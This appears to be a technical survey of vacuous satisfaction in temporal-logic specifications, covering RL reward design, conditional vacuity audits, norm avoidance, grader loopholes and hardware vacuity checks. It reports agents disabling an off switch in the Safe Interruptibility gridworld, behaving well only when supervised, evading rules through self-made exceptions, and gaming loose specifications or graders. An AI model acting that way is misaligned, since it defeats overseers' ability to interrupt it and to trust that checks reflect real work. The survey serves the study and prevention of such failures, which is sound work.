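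### How a formula becomes a reward

Designers usually choose rewards by hand, and *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can fail. An agent has to reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The other reaches the goal safely with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. The second action is better because the first never completes the task. Suppose the goal is worth 1, each step in a bad state carries a fixed penalty, and rewards lose 20% of their value with every step of delay. If p is 0.1, the second action has the higher expected reward whenever the penalty is above 0.16. If p is 0.3, no penalty makes the second action score higher, because the expected penalty from getting stuck is 1.5 times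 the penalty for a single pass through a bad state.

Littman and colleagues instead write the task as a formula, "not bad U goal", and have the agent maximize the probability of satisfying it. For episodes of limited length, Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, turns a formula into a reward as follows:

1. Alongside the environment's state, the program stores the part of the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For G(act → F reset), this is at first the formula itself.
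2. After each step, the program updates this remainder. If act becomes true, the remainder becomes "F reset and G(act → F reset)". When reset becomes true, "F reset" drops out.
3. At the end of the episode the remainder is either true or false, and the agent receives 1 or 0.

The agent's average reward is then exactly its probability of satisfying the formula. For tasks that never end, a common substitute is to reward each visit to an accepting state of an automaton built from the formula. According to *PlatoLTL* (2026), this only approximates the probability and biases the agent towards early satisfaction. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extends the automaton method to real-valued signals with deadlines. Any policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 under this extension satisfies the specification with probability 1.

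Others use robustness as the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this, partly because a high average score can come from a few runs with very large margins while many others violate the specification. Another drawback is that, for a rule with an "if", the score can rise as the agent moves away from the trigger, as it did for the slow car.

### Why avoiding the trigger earns more

Suppose an agent is trained to maximize the probability of satisfying G(act → F reset), and that after triggering act it reaches reset 90% of the time. If it never triggers act, the formula always holds. A policy that triggers act in a fraction t of episodes therefore satisfies the formula with probability 1 − 0.1t, which is highest at t = 0. Not triggering act is optimal for any success rate below 100%, even 99.9%.

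If the agent can meet the obligation with certainty, both kinds of policy earn 1, so the reward favors neither. Some reward schemes break this tie. Ordinary linear temporal logic is hard to learn from, because no finite number of trials can distinguish a state the agent never leaves from one it leaves with very small probability. Littman and colleagues therefore let each temporal operator expire with a small probability at every step. If "F reset" expires before the agent reaches reset, the agent fails, so any delay between act and reset lowers its probability of success, even in an otherwise deterministic environment.

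Avoiding the trigger is sensible if act stands for something dangerous, but it makes the policy useless if act stands for accepting a delivery. The formula is the same in both cases, so a designer who wants the trigger to occur must require it explicitly. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) includes a task whose formula does this. The formula contains the implication that a robot holding a crate must keep hold of it until it reaches region B, but it also requires the robot to be in region B with a crate at some point, so a robot that never picks one up fails.

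*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) makes a similar correction. It adapts a specification language used to monitor aircraft and other physical systems. The original language had an operator for "up to n repetitions" of a behaviour, which zero repetitions would satisfy, so the paper replaces it with one that requires a stated number.

### Two paths across a frozen lake

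Bacchiani's audit asks which parts of a formula mattered to a policy that satisfies it. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. In the audited version, one optional square makes act true and another makes reset true. The specification is

φ = F goal ∧ G not hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves each and avoid every hole. The first visits the act square and later the reset square, while the second never visits act. Both satisfy φ with probability 1 and earn the same task reward, so the usual report of success rate and reward would be the same for both.

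To distinguish the two paths, the audit replaces part of the formula with the constant that makes the formula strongest, as in vacuity detection for models. Replacing reset with "false" turns the last clause into G not act. The second path still satisfies the strengthened formula, so reset had no effect on whether that path satisfied the original. The first path violates the strengthened formula, so its visit to reset was necessary to satisfy the original.

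A policy may behave differently from one episode to the next, so Bacchiani turns this test into a proportion. The conditional vacuity of a part ψ under a policy π is

V = 1 − Pr(the run violates φ[ψ ← ⊥], given that it satisfies φ)

where ⊥ is the strengthening constant. For reset, V is 1 on the path without act and 0 on the other. A policy that chose between them by tossing a coin would have V = 0.5. If a policy never satisfies φ, V is undefined, and the thing to explain is the failure.

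Under the definitions for models, by contrast, a single trace is enough to show that a part matters. A policy that triggered act once in a million episodes would pass an ordinary vacuity check on reset, but its V would be 0.999999. V is more informative for a learned policy because it measures how much of the policy's success involved the clause.

### Was the vacuity forced or chosen?

A high V may result from the environment. If walls cut off the act square, no policy can visit it, and V is 1 for every policy. Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, the lowest V that any policy can achieve while still satisfying φ with at least a chosen probability. Subtracting the floor from a policy's V gives the policy's avoidable vacuity. In FrozenLake, the floor for reset is 0 because of the first path.

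In small environments, a program can find the floor exactly by trying every plan of action or by linear programming. In the linear programming method, the variables are how often a policy visits each state, and the program repeatedly halves the interval that contains the floor.

The second comparison, the matched-reference excess, is a policy's V minus the average V of other trained policies that perform about equally well. Two policies perform about equally well if their probabilities of satisfaction differ by at most 0.02 and their task rewards differ by at most 5% of the possible range.

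Bacchiani trained 50 policies on FrozenLake with each of three rewards. The task-only reward ignores φ. The sparse reward is the one described above, paid only at the end. The shaped reward adds payments along the way according to how close the run is to satisfying φ. The results for reset were:

| Reward | Average excess | 95% interval | Policies that never visit act |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
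| shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |
| task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |

The count of 44 covers the policies with a positive excess under sparse reward. The other two counts, 24 and 28, follow from the published averages. This version of FrozenLake is deterministic, so each trained policy either always visits act or never does, and no other whole numbers reproduce all three averages. One task-only policy did not satisfy φ and has no V.

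The counts matter because the excess only compares policies with each other, so it must average about zero across the whole pool, however common vacuity is. Almost half of the shaped-reward policies never triggered the reset clause, although their excess of −0.165 suggests that they generally used it. Of the 50 policies trained without any reference to φ, 49 satisfied it anyway, so on this map the formula was hardly needed to get the behaviour it describes.

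The difference between 44 and 24 is nevertheless large, even though the two rewards favour exactly the same policies in theory. A plausible cause is the early phase of training, when the agent moves almost at random and gets the sparse reward only for complete successes. A random run that steps on act must also reach reset to succeed, so the first successes are more likely to be runs that missed act. The experiment does not test this explanation. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and smaller, with different training settings and with a second learning algorithm, which makes the result less likely to be an accident of one set-up, but it still covers only a single small map.

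### The other environments

For most of the environments, Bacchiani had to write the formula as well, because the published versions came with rewards but no specification. The results therefore say little about how often published policies are vacuous. They are more useful as examples of what a high success rate can conceal:

| Environment | Audited requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | after a maintenance warning, visit the depot | every policy avoided the warning |
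| OfficeWorld | collect coffee and mail in either order, then deliver | every policy succeeded; the order varied |
| Water Tank | after a switch, stay in the new mode for a while | the clause mattered in every successful run |
| Absent Supervisor | avoid the punished square even when nobody is watching | satisfied with probability 0.5 under task-only and sparse reward, 1 under shaped reward |
| Safe Interruptibility | reach the goal without disabling the off switch | 47 of 50 task-only policies disabled it; none of the others did |
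| Whisky and Gold | reach the gold without drinking the whisky | 27 of 50 task-only policies always succeeded; all of the others did |

The last three come from the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments that researchers at DeepMind built to provoke particular kinds of misbehaviour.

In Taxi, V for the depot visit was 1 in every policy, whatever the reward. Bacchiani classes this as invariance and advises engineers to attribute the role of such a clause to the environment, not the training. That advice is sound if the floor is also 1. But if 15 trained policies all avoid a warning, they may do so only because avoidance was convenient, in which case another policy could have triggered the warning and dealt with it.

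The OfficeWorld formula allows two orders, coffee first or mail first, and each was idle in about half of the policies. This is mostly to be expected, since a successful run uses one order and leaves the other idle. The informative result is that the choice of reward had no detectable effect on which order was idle.

In Absent Supervisor, the clause is G(supervisor absent → not punished). If the supervisor is absent in half of the episodes, a policy that behaves well only under observation would be expected to satisfy the formula with probability 0.5. It would succeed exactly when the supervisor was present, so the clause would hold vacuously in every successful episode. With shaped reward, all 50 policies satisfied the formula with probability 1.

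In Safe Interruptibility, the task reward favours pressing a button that disables interruption, but policies that press it never satisfy the formula. The policies trained on the formula did not press the button and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest that the environment allows. The conflict is milder in Whisky and Gold, where the task-only policies caught up when Bacchiani trained them for longer.

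Sometimes training produces no satisfying policy, so vacuity cannot arise. On two larger grids, where the agent must visit coloured squares in order, neither task-only nor sparse reward produced a satisfying policy in 28 and 11 attempts, even after a million or more episodes. Shaped reward succeeded in every attempt.

### Weakening a clause and retraining

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, training again and comparing the policies can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. Suppose every run that satisfies φ_strong also satisfies φ_weak, and some policy satisfies φ_strong with probability 1. That policy also satisfies φ_weak with probability 1. Because sparse reward is given only for satisfaction, the policy earns the maximum under both objectives.

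In FrozenLake, weakening the reset clause as far as possible removes it, leaving F goal ∧ G not hole. Both eight-move paths are optimal under φ and under this weaker formula. Training on either formula can produce either path, so two trained policies may differ only because chance led to different, equally good paths.

The same holds for the shaped reward. At each step it adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is a number that measures progress towards satisfying the formula. Over a whole episode these differences cancel, except for the last Φ minus the first. The first does not depend on the policy. The last has one value a if the run satisfies the formula and a lower value b if it does not. The average total is therefore

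c + k · Pr(the run satisfies the formula)

with c and k fixed and k positive, and the policies that maximize it are the same as for sparse reward. This is a special case of a result by Ng and colleagues from 1999, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) summarizes. Payments of this form can speed up learning, but they do not change which policy is best. Other kinds of shaping may change it.

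The theorem is correct, but Bacchiani's warning goes further than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that weakening a formula need not change the behaviour it requires, but a systematic difference over many training runs can still be meaningful. The main FrozenLake result is itself such a difference. Sparse and shaped reward have identical best policies, yet 44 policies avoided act under one and 24 under the other, and Bacchiani attributes this to the reward. A consistent difference between 50 runs with a clause and 50 without it should likewise be attributed to the clause. The theorem does mean that a single pair of runs proves nothing, and that finding no difference does not show that the clause was irrelevant.

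Many weakened formulas are also unsuitable because different replacements can produce the same formula. For example, replacing reset with "true" and replacing act with "false" both remove the clause G(act → F reset), so retraining on the result cannot show which of the two parts mattered. Bacchiani calls this a collision. A weakened formula may also be trivially true, or equivalent to the original in the given environment.

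To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani screened 173 published task specifications from two projects, DeepLTL and Reward Machines, which contain 4,526 occurrences of parts that one could weaken. Of these, 3,482 had collisions and 1,297 were parts that every successful run needs, such as goal in F goal (some occurrences had both problems). Only 631, or 14%, passed the screen. The screen involved no policies, so this figure describes the specifications and the method of weakening them. It does not measure whether the clauses influenced training.

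A control experiment on FrozenLake checked that influence is detectable when the two objectives really differ. One objective required a visit to act and the other forbade it. Each was fully achievable, and both allowed the same task reward. In 50 runs per objective, every policy learned its own objective. Bacchiani compared the squares the two groups visited, using a measure that is zero when their distributions of visits are the same. The difference was 0.618, against a threshold of 0.026 for differences between random seeds (p = 0.0005).

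This result was almost guaranteed, because no run can satisfy both objectives and every agent learned to satisfy its own. It confirms that the measure works, but it cannot show whether a particular clause in a specification shaped a policy, because most clauses have no natural opposite that leaves the rest of the task unchanged.

### Larger environments

All these calculations rely on environments with a few states and actions, where a table can hold the value of every action in every state. Exact computation provides the floor, the best achievable reward and the proof that training has converged. An agent controlled by a neural network, or one that moves through continuous space, has far too many states for this. Bacchiani proposes the following replacements but has not tried them:

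| Quantity | Small environments | Larger environments |
|---|---|---|
| probability of satisfaction and V | exact | estimates from sampled episodes, with confidence intervals |
| comparable policies | exact matching on success and reward | nearest neighbours among summaries of the policies |
| environmental floor | enumeration or linear programming | constrained optimization on samples, or statistical model checking |

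The first replacement is easy because a program can still check each recorded run exactly, but it weakens the verdict. If act never occurs in 300 successful episodes, its true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. The floor is much harder to replace because it concerns the best of all possible policies, and a policy that uses the clause may exist even if a sampling method fails to find one.

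Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use sampled runs, including runs in continuous space, to measure which parts of a task a policy acted on, when, and how well. Their specifications are trees whose leaves are simple formulas such as "reach A" and whose branches determine whether the parts come in sequence, together or as alternatives. A program divides each run into the segments in which each leaf applies and scores each one by its robustness. The results are then averaged over many episodes. For a leaf that contains an implication, the average would also need a count of triggers, since a policy that never triggers the rule can score highly.

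The easiest way to check a finished policy is probably to force the trigger. Bacchiani recommends adding test scenarios that do so, and choosing, among equally good policies, one that exercises the clause. In FrozenLake, this could mean starting the agent on the act square to see whether it then goes to reset, since runs that always avoid the square don't show what the agent would do if something else put it there.

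### Making a rule stop applying

An agent can also escape a rule by bringing about one of its exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. In one example, a driverless tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It is rewarded more for carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds, which satisfies G(not late → not speeding).

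As in FrozenLake, the agent made an antecedent false, but conditional vacuity would not detect this. Replacing speeding with "true" strengthens the formula to G late, which the run violates because the tram was on time at the start, so V for that clause is 0. The clause did constrain the tram while it was on schedule, and the problem is how the tram became late.

Alcaraz therefore tests whether the agent is responsible for an exception, meaning that some other available action would have made the exception less likely. The agent learns separate estimates of future violations, of behaviour that only a self-made exception permits, and of ordinary reward. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then narrows these to the ones that rely least on self-made exceptions, and finally chooses among the remaining actions by expected reward.

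Alcaraz compared this method and two refinements with the reward-maximizing policy in six small environments:

| Method | Correct in |
|---|---|
| maximize reward | 1 of 6 |
| avoid self-made exceptions | 4 of 6 |
| also prefer reaching goals and obeying the rule, even where an exception applies | 5 of 6 |
| also allow exceptions that arise in pursuit of another goal | 6 of 6 |

The first refinement applies when a car's road is blocked and the car did not cause the blockage. The car may drive on the pavement, but should take a detour if there is one. The second concerns a household that may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its best share of a common energy supply. A household that deliberately uses less so that it can stockpile cheap power is avoiding the rule. Alcaraz thinks a household that uses less because it gave some to its neighbours may rightly buy, but accepts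 that others may disagree and prefer the first refinement.

The score of six out of six is weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere, because Alcaraz both designed the environments and judged which behaviour was correct, and each environment had only a handful of states and no randomness. The refinements also require the designer to mark which states count as goals, and they would mistake an agent's behaviour for cheating if it caused an exception for a legitimate reason that the designer had not listed.

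### Tasks that demand too little

A learned policy can also satisfy every clause non-vacuously and still do almost nothing useful, because the specification is too loose. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives an example in which an agent has to walk back and forth between an office and a coffee room forever. When the formula required it to "eventually" visit each place, again and again, the agent learned to stand still nearly all the time and very occasionally make a random move. These moves eventually complete each round, but a round takes exponentially long. The agent walked between the rooms when a tighter formula required it to be in the office after one step and then allowed five steps for each leg.

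Tests for a finished agent can have the same weakness. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) derived mutations from real faults in reinforcement learning programs and used the mutants to judge test scenarios. Their tool could distinguish strong generators of test scenarios from weak ones, so a developer can use it to decide whether an agent has been tested in enough difficult situations.

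Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to write specifications, which creates a particularly direct incentive towards vacuity. *SpecRL* (2026) rewards a model for contracts that a verifier accepts. An empty contract that verifies can earn more than a serious attempt that fails, and the model may then need many updates to rediscover useful contracts. The training program therefore gives zero reward for trivial clauses such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, for contracts that rely on `assume`, and for any change to the code under verification. A filter that looked only for those literal clauses would miss contradictory preconditions such as those of `Double`, but a smoke test would catch them.

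For software agents more generally, *Bounded Loops* found completion checks that accept a missing result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar fault in τ-bench, which tests how well agents handle customers' requests under a company's rules. In some tasks the agent should refuse, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks only that the database has not changed. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. As with the crate, the remedy is to require the trigger. The grader would have to check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer no.

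## False alarms and wrong specifications that pass every check

Requiring the trigger, as a better τ-bench grader would, makes sense only if someone wants the trigger to occur, and many properties concern events that should never happen. Suppose an arbiter for two users has a signal, error, that comes on if both users hold a grant at once, and an engineer writes G(error → F reset). If the circuit never issues two grants at once, error stays false, and a vacuity check reports that "F reset" does not affect whether the property holds. The engineer expected this and wants to keep the rule in case a later version of the circuit does issue two grants at once.

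Rules reused across many systems also cause such reports. *Finding Environment Guarantees* (Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, 2007) describes a traffic light that changes on a timer. It satisfies the rule "whenever a car trips the sensor, the light eventually turns green", but only because the light would turn green anyway. An engineer could replace the rule with the stronger G F green. However, stakeholders often agree on a list of properties once and keep it through several releases, so engineers are reluctant to edit it. The same list may also have to apply to lights that do wait for a car.

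In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), 12 of 113 clauses meant to deny access requests applied to no request. One of them restricts "registered private receivers" of electronic documents, but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. Three independent translations of this rule were vacuous, and the rule would take effect as soon as someone registered a receiver. The check gives the same report for six test clauses that are vacuous by mistake, because they use informal names from the policy's text instead of the names in the data.

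### Choosing which reports to show

The oldest way to reduce false alarms is to test fewer parts of the formula. In AG(p → AX(q → AX r)), the 1997 method of Beer and colleagues replaces only r. It reports a vacuous pass if p never occurs, or if q never holds one step after p. It reports nothing if r always holds two steps after p, whether or not q holds in between, because Beer and colleagues did not consider such cases interesting. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* (2013), Ben-David and Kupferman object that nobody had formally justified this choice. The method can also miss bugs, since it skips the replacements that exposed the ones Purandare and Somenzi found in their multiplier.

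At Intel, Flaisher instead checked every part and tried to make the reports easier to read. One Intel rule was essentially G(c → X not c), where c was an expression in four signals. A wrong assumption about the environment had fixed one of these signals at false, so c was never true. Replacing the whole second c gives G(not c), which makes the problem obvious. Replacing a single signal inside c gives a long formula with little visible connection to the original. Flaisher's tool therefore starts with the largest parts and skips the subparts of any part it finds idle. This at most doubles the number of model-checking runs, and the user decides which reports to ignore.

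Most of the useful reports at Intel came from assumptions that removed too much of the model. In a power-management controller, an engineer wanted to assume that one state leads to either of two others, but wrote a bitwise OR of their codes. One of the codes was 111, so the result was also 111, and under that assumption the controller could never move to the other state. Another report revealed a design bug that prevented the condition for a transition from ever arising.

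Chechik and her co-authors report a property as vacuous only if the environment alone guarantees it. Their tool replaces the component under test with one whose outputs vary freely and checks the property again. If a property of all runs still holds, the component did not contribute to it. They tried this on a model of TCAS II, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Three of the four properties they checked held whatever the aircraft's own system did, including that it never switches directly from "climb faster" to "descend faster". The model had been simplified so far that the other aircraft determined the advice. For the fourth property, an ordinary vacuity check raised an alarm that they consider misleading, and their method did not report it. The checks took 4 to 6 seconds each, compared with 21 to 41 on the full model.

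Ben-David and Kupferman agree that such cases are always worth reporting, but believe that this filter misses other real problems. It would miss Intel's design bug, for example, because a component with freely varying outputs would violate the property.

### Ranking reports by surprise

Ben-David and Kupferman keep all the reports and rank them by how likely the strengthened formula is to hold on a random trace, where each atomic proposition is true with probability 1/2 at each moment, independently of everything else. The engineer should first look at the reports whose strengthened formula holds in the system but is unlikely to hold by chance.

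For P1, the two strengthened formulas are G(not req) and G F grant. A random trace satisfies G(not req) with probability 0, since a request will turn up sooner or later, and G F grant with probability 1. Any formula that starts with G has probability 0 or 1, because if the part after G can fail at all on a random trace, it almost surely fails at some moment. Most specifications start with G, so this ranking has only two levels for them. To refine it, Ben-David and Kupferman drop the outer G and measure how far the replacement lowers the probability of what remains:

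| Property without G | Probability | After the replacement | Probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: req → F grant | 1 | not req | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P1: req → F grant | 1 | F grant | 1 | 0 |
| P2: not req → X not grant | 3/4 | X not grant | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| P2: not req → X not grant | 3/4 | req | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A vacuity check on the arbiter without requests produces one report for each property. The ranking puts G(not req) above G X not grant, which helps because the missing requests cause both. The drop in probability is smaller when a formula lists many alternatives. If signal a must lead to one of five signals at the next step, removing one of the five lowers the probability by only 1/64.

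Computing the exact probability is PSPACE-complete, so Ben-David and Kupferman also give an estimate that takes time proportional to the formula's length. The estimate treats the parts of a formula as independent, so it gives "p and not p" a probability of 1/4 instead of 0. Ben-David and Kupferman welcome most of these errors because the errors tend to move oddly written formulas up the list.

They support the ranking with worked examples and their own sense of which reports matter, and have not tried it on reports from a real project. The assumption that every fact is true half the time also causes trouble with defensive rules. G(error → F reset) has the same form as P1, so the report that no error ever occurs gets the same high rank as the report that no request ever occurs. The table compares the three filters on rules of the form G(p → F q):

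| Cause of the vacuous pass | Needs fixing? | 1997 method | Environment check | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model of the users never sends a request | yes | reports it | reports it | high |
| the traffic light runs on a timer | usually not | silent | silent | low |
| the design rules out an error | no | reports it | silent | high |
| a design bug rules out a wanted event | yes | reports it | silent | high |

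All three methods treat the unwanted error and the wanted event alike, because in both cases the design prevents p. Only a person knows whether p should occur. The engineer can specify that the error should not occur by adding G(not error) as a separate property. The tool can then deduce from the properties alone that G(error → F reset) is vacuous, and leave it out of the list. If a later design lets the error occur, G(not error) fails, alerting the engineer.

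### How many reports engineers dismiss

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many vacuity warnings are false alarms. Ben-David and Kupferman write that designers tend to disparage vacuity results, and that some tools now report only special cases to avoid losing their users' patience. They base the second claim on a personal communication about experience at IBM in Haifa. Purandare and Somenzi found that most of their vacuous passes led to better verification, but they did not give a number, and they were judging their own tool.

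The closest thing to a count of false alarms comes from the JavaCard project at Thales, where all 37 smoke-test warnings on the final specification pointed to intended vacuities. But IBM's engineers traced every vacuous pass in their first runs to a real problem. The share of false alarms probably rises as a project matures, because the team fixes the real faults and the intended vacuities remain.

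### A requirement that nobody wrote down

Suppose the customer also wanted the arbiter never to grant cancelled requests. Nobody passed this on, so the arbiter has no cancel signal, and a user who cancels a print job still gets the printer one step later. Neither P1 nor P2 refers to cancelling, yet both pass non-vacuously and together they cover all three states. The stricter set P2, P3 and P4 even passes the completeness test, which considers only the inputs that appear in the properties.

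Neither check could have found this, because both change only the formulas and the model, which don't include the customer's wish. Purandare and Somenzi describe both checks as measuring "how snugly the properties fit the model", and here the fit is perfect. The interesting witness s0, s1, s2 doesn't help much either, because it shows a request and then a grant. To see the problem, a reader would have to wonder what else a user might do in s1.

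Translating each requirement on the customer's list does catch the omission. "Cancelled requests are never granted" should become G(cancel → X not grant), but the model has no signal called cancel, so the engineer finds the gap before attempting any proof. If the engineer then adds cancel as an input that users can set in s1, the model checker refutes the new rule. The rule also conflicts with the old ones. If the only request is a cancelled one, P1 requires a later grant, P2 allows a grant only at the next step, and the new rule forbids it there. P1 was therefore already wrong and has to exempt cancelled requests.

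Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues found omissions of this kind in OpenTitan by comparing the behaviour of the unmodified blocks with the documentation. Their framework reported nine contradictions in four blocks, and all nine were real. One concerned a disabled channel in the pattern generator and explained all 31 of that block's assertions that had failed on the unmodified circuit. This method depends on somebody having written the requirement down. If the customer never mentioned cancelling, the fault will probably be found only when people try the printer.

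### A formula that works but means something else

Suppose an engineer wanted P1 to require a grant one step after every request, but wrote F instead of X. The arbiter grants at the next step, so P1 passes, and its witness shows the prompt grant the engineer intended. The mistake matters only later, when someone changes the arbiter to take a thousand steps and P1 still passes.

To find the mistake, the author needs a trace that P1 accepts but the author would reject. The author can write a few traces that should be rejected, such as one with the grant three steps late, and check whether P1 accepts them. The completeness test finds such traces automatically, as in the earlier example where a request at moment 1 waits until moment 5.

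Purandare and Somenzi suggest letting the tool replace temporal operators too. This would flag P1 on the arbiter, as the broader definition from Dong and colleagues does. But the tool would also flag P1 if its author had chosen F deliberately, so catching this mistake automatically means accepting more false alarms.

### One trigger is enough

A vacuity check needs only one trace on which each part of the formula matters. Suppose a modelling error sends the arbiter from s2 to a new idle state, s3, whose only transition leads back to itself. Users can then make only one request ever. That request makes G(not req) fail, and the other three strengthened formulas also fail, so the check finds no vacuity. Coverage is still 100%, because flipping grant in any of the four states violates P1 or P2. The witness now ends in s3 instead of s0, but both are idle states with the same labels, so it looks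 normal.

A cover property for a request after an earlier grant would be unreachable here and would expose the error. The engineer has to think to write it, though, since a cover for the antecedent of P1 succeeds. Tests that send several requests in a row would also fail immediately.

### Mistakes copied from the design

Mali and Karfa had a language model write assertions from the code of a faulty four-bit adder. Each stage of an adder should pass on a carry if at least two of its three input bits are 1. The faulty version had an "and" where an "or" belonged:

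carry = (A and B) or ((B and C) and (A and C))

The second half is true only when all three bits are 1, and the first half is already true then, so the circuit ignores the incoming carry C and computes "A and B". It therefore adds 1 and 3 and gets 0. Only 5 of the model's 14 assertions held on the correct adder.

An assertion that the carry equals "A and B" passes non-vacuously on the faulty adder. It also fails on most mutants of the carry logic, so it raises the coverage score. The correct assertion fails on this design, so it adds nothing to the score until someone repairs the adder. A team that judges its assertions by coverage alone would therefore prefer the wrong one. A test of 1 + 3 reveals the fault, as does an assertion written from the definition of addition rather than from the code.

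Mali and Karfa therefore recommend deriving assertions from the specification and using the code only to match signal names. Zheng and colleagues note that a model without the code has more trouble getting signals and timing right. When Mali and Karfa generated 20 assertions from the adder's specification, four used a signal that did not exist in the circuit. Comparing signal names catches these errors, but checking assertions against the faulty adder cannot reveal its incorrect carry if the assertions repeat the mistake.
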